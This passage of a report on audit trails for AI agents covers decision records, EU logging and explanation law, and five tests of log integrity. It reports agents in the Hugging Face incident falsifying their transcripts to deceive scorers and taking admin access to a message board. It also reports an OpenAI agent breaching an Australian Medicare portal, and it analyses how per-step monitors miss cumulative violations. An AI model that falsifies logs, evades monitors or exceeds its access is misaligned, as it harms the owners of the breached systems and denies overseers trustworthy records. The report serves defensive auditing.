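| Did agents work together? | links between messages and the actions that wrote them | most of the links, after its own tracing |
| Did agents hide what they did? | a log that agents can't reach | transcripts that agents had partly falsified |
| Would they have gone further? | the model itself, for new tests | no access, because OpenAI had locked the model away |

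The missing times are the most avoidable of these gaps, because a timestamp takes only a few bytes. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct timestamps for every action in the time available, so the researchers estimated the missing ones and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the test computers had been reset. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

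The falsified entries are more worrying. Agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such entries. All those that METR found were small, obvious tests, but its search missed at least one known case, and subtler falsifications would be harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither report explains the discrepancy. The falsified entries are a reason to have the enforcement point write the audit record from what it actually executes, on a system the agent cannot change.

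METR had a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the software that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered old messages but can't rule it out. Regular hashes of the board, held by an outsider, would have reduced the doubt, but companies rarely take such precautions with a system they don't think of as a log.

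OpenAI shut down and locked the model for good security reasons, so METR could not rerun the agents to see what they would have done under other conditions. A company that wants to be able to rerun its agents has to preserve the model, its instructions and its tools along with the records, in a place where the model can be run safely.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent had the task of researching medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, it gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of old agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal,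 on 10 September, another 29 days later. The email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI's records were detailed enough to answer many questions after all that time. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But a complete record is of little use until someone searches it, and OpenAI began reviewing past activity only after the Hugging Face breach.

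The Australian government had no comparable evidence and first learned of the breach from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

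OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform affected organisations even with partial information. Good records make that easier because a company can immediately look up the time, the system and the files touched, and investigate the agent's reasons later.

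### Whether reviewers can keep up

People could not have read the Hugging Face transcripts. METR says most of them are very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only two million tokens, together they would contain about two billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them.

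The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

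GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. An investigator can reduce this risk by using an unrelated model, but some models will refuse the work. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

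In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said its wider review was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, at more than 500,000 US dollars a day, Information Age reports. The company has informed over 100 organisations of incidents so far. These figures show the cost of searching raw transcripts for misconduct after the fact, but not how much misconduct the search misses. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its analysis either, and METR knows of its own errors only from spot checks.

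Decision records are much easier to review because ordinary code can search them. A query can find every refund above 400 euros, or every payment without a matching record, in seconds and without a language model's judgement. People still have to decide whether a refund was proper. At three minutes each, the 600 refunds in the replay would take 30 hours, which the shop can manage once. A company whose agents take a million actions a day could not review them all continuously. Even if a rule sent only 1 per cent of those actions to reviewers, the 10,000 cases would take 500 hours a day, enough work for more than 60 full-time staff.

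Such a company has to decide which records people will read. If they read only what the gate flags, nobody looks at the approvals, where Lampson expected mistakes to go unnoticed. Reviewers could read all the largest payments and a small random sample of everything else. The company can use the sample to estimate how many improper actions pass and to test any model that reads the rest. It can also limit the number of actions that need approval to the number its reviewers can read properly, and hold the remaining high-risk actions until someone is free.

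## Giving regulators and affected people what the law asks for

A company decides which records its own staff read, but the law may also require it to keep logs, let a public authority inspect them, and give reasons to a person affected by a decision. These duties are separate, so a company can meet one while failing another. For example, a log that only the company's engineers can interpret doesn't help a customer understand why they were refused. If the company sends the customer a clear letter but keeps no log, an inspector has nothing to check the letter against.

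| Duty | Who gets the information | Main EU provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | the company itself | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 |
| Allow inspection | a public authority | AI Act, Article 21; GDPR, Article 58 |
| Give reasons | the person affected | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Article 15 |

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The Act doesn't mention agents, so the classification depends on what an agent does. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses: scoring credit applications, filtering CVs, deciding who gets healthcare benefits, pricing insurance and triaging emergency calls. The article calls developers' agents "probably high-risk", which is true in those fields but too broad for agents in general. The shop's refund agent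 does none of these things, so the Act would probably not require the shop to log the agent's actions. That could change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the agent would then be judging their creditworthiness.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It names three purposes for the logs:

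- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider, the company that developed or sells the system, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, the company that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

The article does not require a log to record the reason for each verdict or the version of the rules, or to reveal tampering. For request B, a log with only the time, the tool and the word "denied" might be enough for all three purposes, though no court has tested this.

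Legislators specified what logs must contain for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even these logs don't have to record why the system reported a match.

Article 13 also requires the provider to explain how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. For a gate like the shop's, the instructions would have to explain that an empty list of determining rules means no rule permitted the action. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Financial firms can keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

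Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Help Net Security's article predates the change and gives the old deadline of August 2026. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and authorities must take a company's size into account.

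A log that somebody could have altered unnoticed can still have value as evidence, since an inspector can compare it with the payment system's records. The article's author, who is building a tool for signing logs, goes too far in arguing that such a log has none. But a company that relies on an unprotected log will have to find other records to support it when it needs evidence.

### Two unfinished standards

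Because Article 12 sets out only purposes, companies will look to technical standards for the details. Two are in preparation. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log events in AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects its requirements to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements.

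The international standard is further along. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and by June it had reached the final-draft stage. The German standards institute now lists the text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international version is finished. The European version is still a final draft (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)).

The European standard went out to national members for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If it is published on schedule, companies will have about six months to apply it before Article 12 takes effect. A related quality management standard came out in July 2026, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

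Neither text seems to call for a full decision record. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the international draft as of December 2025. Under the draft, a system would log events during normal operation, when an automated monitor raises a problem, and when a person intervenes. Most of the required contents concern errors: the error code and its severity, what failed, any retries and fallbacks, whom the system notified, and how it recovered. A gate that correctly blocks request B has made no error, and VDE mentions no field for the rules behind a verdict. The draft does not prescribe a fixed layout, but an annex offers a sample data structure that companies can adapt.

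The European draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a refund that the gate stopped or a manager's approval that never arrived could count as an event. It defines traceability more narrowly. The logs must let an authority verify that the system worked like the version the provider put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inspector could confirm both points for the refund agent without learning why request B failed.

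The draft goes further than Article 12 on two other points. First, it has a clause on protecting logs, and it defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which is more than a hash chain can show. Second, it links storage time to harm, so the provider of a system that could cause irreversible harm would have to keep logs until somebody could identify the harm and trace its cause. All of this may change before publication.

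### The right to an explanation

The main European ruling on explaining automated decisions concerns an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It declined to say more, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

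A Viennese court asked an expert what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to release a year of scores calculated under the same rule, so that CK could check the information she was given. The court then asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR requires.

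In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand. Sending a formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard. The explanation is meant to let the person express a view and contest the decision, which they can't do without knowing the reasons.

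The Court then suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the national court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the Court offered it as one option for a national judge, so a company can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

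For request B, such an explanation could say that the shop would have paid the 480 euros if the refund had been going to the original account and the customer had received fewer than four refunds in the past 30 days. The shop has to explain the rules "actually applied", meaning those in force on the day, so it needs the rule version from the record. If it had a language model write a plausible reason from today's rules, it could repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of giving an explanation that doesn't match the decision.

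It is debatable whether this right covers the refund agent. The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal by a gate that staff can't overrule may well count as automated, and refusing money that a customer is legally owed could count as a legal effect. CK's case involved only 10 euros a month, so the shop shouldn't assume that 480 euros is too little, although the Court did not rule on that threshold.

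Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision using the output of a high-risk system. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III. Someone who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. To answer, the deployer needs a record of what the human decision-maker saw and decided, as well as the gate's verdict. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the person this right.

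### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, the US rule on equal access to credit, is more specific about content. A lender that turns down an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score.

In other ways the rule requires less than a counterfactual. According to its official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. The applicant learns which factor was the problem but not how many years of residence would have been enough.

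The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. This makes sense for a credit score, where dozens of factors may each contribute a little. It makes less sense for a gate whose rules can each block an application on their own, so a lender that uses one should say when its list is incomplete.

### What supervisors say about agents

Financial and cybersecurity authorities have begun to comment specifically on agents, though mostly in general terms. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), joint guidance for organisations that build or use agents. CISA (2026), the US agency in the group, lists "accountability gaps" among the risks, along with agents gaining excessive permissions and behaving unexpectedly. A summary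 on the website Doolpa says the accountability problem is that logs are hard to parse and decisions are hard to audit. If that is accurate, the agencies are concerned about whether logs are useful as well as whether they exist.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, based on its supervision and on tests with firms (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). It proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply existing ones to AI. Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which led to gaps in auditability and documentation, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. A gate cannot fill such gaps, because a bank's decision records could show every payment an agent made but not who approved the agent's use or what tests it passed beforehand.

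The FCA's view of explanations resembles the Court of Justice's. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA criticised technical explanations that consumers can't understand, and firms that assumed their AI's output was clear without testing it. Consumers should know when a firm is using AI, what it does, what its limits are, and what they can do if something goes wrong (*Building AI The Right Way*, 2026). The shop could show its refusal messages to a few customers and ask what they would do next.

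The FCA also expects firms to include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reporting, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A large payment that the gate stopped at the last moment might qualify as a near-miss. A bank that logs only completed actions, as Zhang's kernel does by default, would have no record of it. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and execution.

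IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has published a toolkit for supervising AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, the toolkit includes recordkeeping among the areas supervisors may examine and distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the first level, a person decides whether to use the system's recommendation. At the second, the system acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person objects, and at the fourth, it acts without any human involvement.

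The shop's rules use two of these levels. P1 lets the agent pay up to 500 euros without approval, and P2 requires a manager's approval. A supervisor can check P2 from the records, because every payment under it should have an earlier approval. A system that acts unless somebody objects is harder to check, because the records look the same whether a manager considered the payment and didn't object or was away. The record would need to show who received the notice, when, and how long they had to respond.

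Researchers recommend more detail than any of these supervisors do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) coordinated the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents includes a principle of auditability, which means that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and that deployers protect the logs against tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the trail coherent.

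This is advice, and the report overstates how far the law already supports it. It says regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. It quotes Article 12 in support, but of the three, the article requires only that the trail be automatic. An inspector should also treat an agent's logged reasoning as a claim to be checked, like any other explanation a model writes.

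### An inspection of request B

Suppose the customer behind request B complains to the data protection authority, and an inspector contacts the shop four months after the refusal. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the inspector can demand all the information needed for the investigation. The shop hands over a decision record with the same fields as the record for request A.

| The inspector asks | Field that answers | Help needed from the shop |
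|---|---|---|
| Did the gate stop the payment? | verdict "deny"; rules enforced; no effect | the payment system's log, to confirm it |
| Who asked for the refund? | staff number, role and login token | the name behind the number |
| Which rules blocked it? | determining rules F1 and F2; rules version 14 | the text of version 14 |
| Which facts did the gate use? | different account; five refunds; source and time of each | the order record and refund ledger, to check the facts |
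| What would have changed the verdict? | all the facts and rule results | none, once the inspector has the rules |
| What did the shop tell the customer? | the stored message | none |
| Has anybody altered the record? | its hash | none, if an outsider holds a later hash |
| Why is the limit four refunds? | none | the policy documents and the person who approved them |

The inspector can check the verdict by applying the five rules to the recorded facts, without relying on the shop's description of it. The inspector can then apply the rules to altered facts to confirm what the shop told the customer, that both the account and the refund count had to change for the verdict to be different.

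The facts are harder to verify. Suppose the customer objects that two of the five refunds corrected a double charge. The record shows that the gate read "five" from the ledger, but only the ledger shows what the five entries were. If the inspector agrees with the customer, the correct count was three, and F2 should not have matched. The refusal still stands because the refund was requested to a different account. But the shop has to correct the ledger, and a new request to the original account would pass at once, even though the shop had told the customer to wait.

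If the shop stores account numbers as keyed hashes, the inspector also needs the original number, from the shop or the customer's bank, to check whether the order record had the right account.

The inspector can't answer the last question in the table from any single record. To judge whether a limit of four is fair, the inspector would want to know why the shop chose it and which customers it affects most. The shop can search its records for every refusal under F2, but the records don't show why those customers had so many refunds. Perhaps one product line was faulty, and the rule mainly penalized the people who had bought it.

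### How long to keep the records

Records may be deleted before anyone asks to inspect them. Suppose the gate blocked request B on 14 May 2026, and the shop deleted its records after six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. A complaint made in January 2027 would come two months after the deletion. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so a lender that notified an applicant of a refusal on 14 May 2026 would have to keep the record until June 2028.

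The GDPR also limits how long the shop can keep these records, because it requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The shop could keep each record for as long as the customer can still dispute the refund, and pause deletion as soon as somebody complains. It also has to keep each old rule text for as long as it keeps any record that refers to it.

### Common formats

Microsoft's and Open Policy Agent's entries are laid out differently, so an inspector may find a different layout at each company. A fixed format would let inspectors use the same queries everywhere and would make missing fields obvious. The FCA is moving towards this kind of automation. It has an interface that lets software read its rules, and it is developing others to collect firms' data.

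The flexibility of ISO/IEC 24970 also has advantages. The standard covers everything from sensors to chatbots, and few fields would make sense for all of them. Companies might also treat a compulsory list as the most they need to record. A reasonable compromise for gates would be a short common core, with room for anything else: the request, the facts with their sources, the rule version, every rule's result, the verdict and the effect. The sample structure in the standard's annex could be a starting point, but companies would have to add the rule results themselves.

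### Confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a record from the person who complains, and the Court of Justice dealt with two of them, trade secrets and other people's data. To withhold either, a company must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, because the authority or court has to weigh each case individually.

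This procedure suits a decision record well. If the inspector wants to compare request B with refusals of other customers' requests, the shop can give the authority those records without showing them to the complainant. Authorities' staff have a legal duty of secrecy, even after they leave.

The shop's policy of never mentioning fraud flags is riskier. A flag is also the customer's personal data, and it decides the outcome whenever F3 matches. The judgment does not cover secrecy to prevent fraud, so the shop would need a separate legal basis for withholding flags. At a minimum, it should be ready to show the authority every flag it has withheld and explain why.

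Detailed logs are a target for attackers because they may contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters, according to Google guidance cited by Bengio and colleagues. The international draft would allow outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Giving an inspector only the requested fields is therefore safer than providing a copy of the whole log.

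### The burden on small firms

Storing the records costs a small company little. A shop that handled 200 refund requests a day would need only about 300 megabytes to keep 25 months of 2-kilobyte records. The main burden is the time people spend writing down why each rule exists, preparing explanations that customers understand, and answering an inspector's questions. In a small shop the owner may have to do all of this, while a bank can give it to a compliance department.

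The FCA expects firms to respond in proportion to the risk of each use, and its report includes sections for smaller firms, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). IOSCO's toolkit also recommends proportionate oversight. But proportionality is vague, and a small firm may find a short list of required fields easier to follow than an instruction to use its judgement.

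A small company will usually buy its agent and gate, and will log whatever the product logs by default. If the default leaves out the matched rule, as Microsoft's example for saving entries to a database does, the company may not notice until somebody asks for a reason. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in the logging and explain it, which puts part of the work on the party best able to do it. The shop's refund agent probably isn't covered by that requirement, so before buying it the shop should ask the supplier to produce the full record of one blocked request.

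## Testing the audit trail and knowing its limits

The full record of one blocked request shows a buyer which fields a product stores, but not whether every refund gets a record or whether the records are right. The shop can find out with five tests, which it should repeat whenever it changes its rules or the gate's software.

Testers should decide what counts as a pass before they look at any records. Zhao recommends writing down the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a conclusion. For example, the vague claim "all our refunds are logged" becomes "every refund the agent's payment account sent in May has an earlier decision record with the verdict 'allow' and the same order, amount and account". The records may support this claim, contradict it, or be too incomplete to settle it. The method is adapted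 from how accountants check financial statements, but nobody has yet tested it on agents.

| Test | Procedure | Pass mark | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match effects | compare the payment system's log with the decision records, in both directions | every payment has a matching "allow", and every "allow" has a payment or a recorded reason for its absence | a payment bypassed the gate, or a record is missing or false |
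| 2. Re-derive verdicts | have an outsider recompute verdicts from the records and the old rule texts | every verdict and rule result agrees | the record is incomplete or wrong, or the gate doesn't follow its written rules |
| 3. Apply the named change | change exactly the facts an explanation names, then evaluate again | every verdict reverses | the explanation leaves out an obstacle or gives a wrong value |
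| 4. Alter a record | change a copy of the log and give it to a checker | the checker reports every alteration and accepts every clean copy | somebody could rewrite the log unnoticed |
| 5. Submit forbidden requests | send harmless requests that break known rules | the gate blocks all of them, and the records give the expected reasons | the shop has a gap in enforcement, a faulty rule or a misleading explanation |

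### Matching payments with records

Looking up the record for each payment reveals refunds that have no record. The reverse check, looking up the payment for each recorded approval, reveals approvals with no matching payment, which may be failed transfers or invented entries.

The comparison needs a log that the agent's own software didn't write. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that call tools for a model and usually also write the log. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps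 only because their test environment kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model.

Tallam calls the evidence in his architecture "complete by construction" because every decision produces a record, but those records don't cover payments that bypass the gate.

An unmatched payment doesn't prove that the agent bypassed the gate. In Zhao's teaching example, a mail gateway lists four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account. The shop can avoid this uncertainty by giving the agent a payment account that nobody else uses.

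### How many payments to check

If both systems store the decision identifier, a program can match every payment. If a person has to do the matching, the shop can check a random sample. Let *p* be the share of payments with no record. The chance that *n* randomly chosen payments all have records is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent or more of the records were missing, the chance of finding every record in a sample of 300 would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A shop that finds all 300 can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the missing share is below about 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records sampled.

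The same calculation applies to any test that finds no failures. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) observed no violations in 80 runs of one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3.7 per cent. Another of their tests also found no failures but had only ten runs, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

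A shop that pays 200 refunds a day pays 73,000 a year, so even with a limit of 1 per cent, 730 of them could lack records. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the shop would have to check about 3,000 refunds and find none missing a record. If one of the 300 payments checked has no record, the claim that every refund has one is false, and the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The shop must draw the sample from the payment system, because refunds with no decision record can't appear in a sample of those records. The calculation also counts refunds regardless of size, so if the largest ones are missing records, they could account for far more than 1 per cent of the money refunded. The shop should check every large refund and sample the rest.

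### Re-deriving verdicts

A log can record an action without helping anyone explain it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result. That action would pass the first test because it was recorded, but it would fail the second.

The shop gives a batch of records and the matching rule texts to someone who didn't build the gate and has no access to the live systems. The batch should include passes, blocks and cases where a rule returned an error. A gate that only applies fixed rules should score 100 per cent. Chernov's prototype scored ten out of ten, but that test took the stored rule results as given, whereas the shop's tester should start from the facts.

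If the tester's verdict differs from the stored one, the shop can run the old version of the gate on the recorded facts. If the old gate reproduces the stored verdict, the facts are probably complete, and either the software doesn't follow the written rule or the tester misread the rule. If the old gate gives a different verdict, the record probably doesn't contain what the gate used that day.

Sometimes the tester can't reach a verdict because a document is missing. The records in Zhu and Wang's design refer to the policy and other documents by hash, so a full replay works only while somebody can still retrieve the originals. If the shop has lost version 14 of its rules, the tester should mark verdicts that depend on it as undecided, since the missing text doesn't show that the gate decided wrongly. The shop should treat the loss as a separate fault.

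### Applying the change an explanation names

The explanation for request B lists two facts, the account and the refund count. A program changes both and evaluates the request under the same version of the rules, using a copy of the gate that cannot pay anyone. The verdict should change to "allow". The program then undoes each change separately, leaving the other in place, and the gate should block the request both times. If it doesn't, the explanation includes an unnecessary change.

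For a request that passed, the program varies the facts that the explanation leaves out. For example, changing whether a manager approved request A should not change the outcome.

An explanation that a program computed from the rules should pass every time. Advice from language models will often fail; in one of Arunkumar's tests, it worked as written in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases.

The shop can also compare pairs of requests without knowing the correct verdict for either. For instance, adding a fraud flag to a recorded request should never turn a block into a pass. Zhu and Wang ran 232 similar comparisons, such as checking that adding a contradiction to a request never made the verdict more lenient. Their prototype passed all of them.

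### Altering a stored record

For the fourth test, someone with administrator access takes a copy of the log, changes a verdict, deletes the last record, inserts a false one, and recomputes all the later hashes to hide the changes. The checker receives altered and clean copies without knowing which is which, along with the latest hash held by the outside party.

The checker should be a program, because careful readers miss most well-made alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records from coding agents and asked readers whether anyone had altered them.

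| Reader | Altered records reported | Clean records wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human annotators, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

A program compared each record in another set with the outside ledger. It detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. The researchers had finalized the program's rules before those records existed.

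A record that was false when the software wrote it needs a different check. When Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent entries as it ran, its hash chain still verified for all 28 records. The shop should therefore also have a test version of its gate write a false entry, then check whether comparing the records with payments reveals it.

### Submitting forbidden requests

The shop can run the fifth test with invented customers and bank accounts it owns, so that a refund that gets through costs nothing. The test needs at least one request that breaks each forbidding rule, one that no rule permits, and one that breaks two rules at once. The shop should also send one of the forbidden payments straight to the payment system with the agent's own credentials, to check that the agent can't bypass the gate.

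The tester also needs requests that should pass, such as a refund of exactly 500 euros, because a gate that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In a benchmark Zhao describes for spotting agents with excessive permissions, a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a combination of five rules based on published security guidance scored only 0.654.

Before testing, someone who didn't write the rules should write down the expected verdict and reasons for each request. Zhu and Wang's test set has eight kinds of action, each with one proper request and 16 faulty or doubtful ones. Their gate gives each refusal fixed codes, such as "amount_bound_mismatch", which a program can compare with the expected ones. If the gate blocks a request for the wrong reason, no money is lost, but the next real customer may get the wrong advice. The tester should also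 check the payment system, in case the gate is in log-only mode and a refused payment went through.

### Wrong rules and false facts

A trail can pass all five tests and still contain refunds that the shop should not have paid. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules to control agents' tool calls, acknowledges that such a system is only as good as its policy. Suppose the shop starts selling in Britain, and P1 compares the number in the request with 500 without checking the currency. A refund of 450 pounds would pass even if it was worth more than 500 euros. An outsider who applied the rule again would reach the same verdict. The fifth test would reveal the mistake only if the tester tried another currency and based the expected verdict on what the shop intended.

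False facts can come from software that works as designed. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented insurance case in which the policy sends an application to a senior person if it has three or more material exceptions. The application starts with four. One program resolves a mismatch between addresses, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third classifies a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The gate that applies the policy then reads a count of one and lets the application through. Each program stayed within its authority, but their combined changes determined the outcome that the gate was supposed to decide.

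The shop's refund count could shrink in the same way if one program merged refunds made on the same day and another left out small goodwill payments. The record would correctly show that the gate read "2 refunds, from the refund ledger", but that count would be too low. Kurady and colleagues recommend that the check recompute such quantities from the original entries. The shop could do this for a sample of its records.

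### Effects the call doesn't mention

The gate evaluates the tool call, but the tool may do more than the call describes. A refund tool could pay the 480 euros correctly and also cancel the rest of the customer's order. The payment log and the decision record would still agree, because neither covers the order system. Zhu and Wang say their design's guarantees do not cover harmful code inside an authorised tool.

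To find such effects, the shop can run the tool on a test order and compare all the connected systems before and after. It should repeat the test when the supplier updates the tool, since the call may look the same even if its effects have changed.

### Harm from permitted steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) labels a violation local if it is visible in the proposed call alone, and cumulative if it is visible only when the call is combined with earlier events. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and then emails a report outside the company, which is a cumulative violation.

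Kurady and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to 100 dollars per purchase without approval and 250 dollars per day. Three purchases of 90 dollars each pass the first limit, but they add up to 270 dollars, which exceeds the second. If no gate checks the daily total, the records show three correct approvals. The refund agent has a similar gap. Under P1 and F2, one customer can receive four refunds of 500 euros within 30 days, a total of 2,000 euros, without a manager seeing any of them.

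Pandey and colleagues tested how often an agent causes this kind of violation. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B, a small open model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed on its own, but the disclosures together could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. The task was artificial, so these rates are weak evidence of how often violations would occur with real calendars.

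The fifth test should include sequences, because forbidden requests sent one at a time would not expose this problem. When *ToolGuardian* removed the part of its system that connects steps, the system still judged single actions correctly but failed on forbidden combinations.

Some violations are visible only by comparing separate runs. Pandey and colleagues imagine an assistant that may tell people when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy times affect which times it offers. The assistant offers ten o'clock when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but eleven when the same slot is a confidential interview. Both times are free, so each offer is acceptable by itself, but the difference shows that the confidential reason influenced the offer.

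A monitor that checks only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably cannot detect a violation that appears only when two runs are compared, because each run is acceptable on its own. In tests, eight of nine language models that reviewed the steps one by one never flagged a problem, and the ninth did so in 3 of 30 trials. When shown both runs together, eight models detected the violation every time and the other did so in 17 of 30 trials.

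Suppose the refund agent is allowed to choose between a refund and a voucher, and it offers vouchers mainly to customers who write poor English. The gate would permit every offer. The shop could use its records to compare customers with similar orders, but no rule tests how well a customer writes, so the records wouldn't include it. The shop would have to go back to the original messages.

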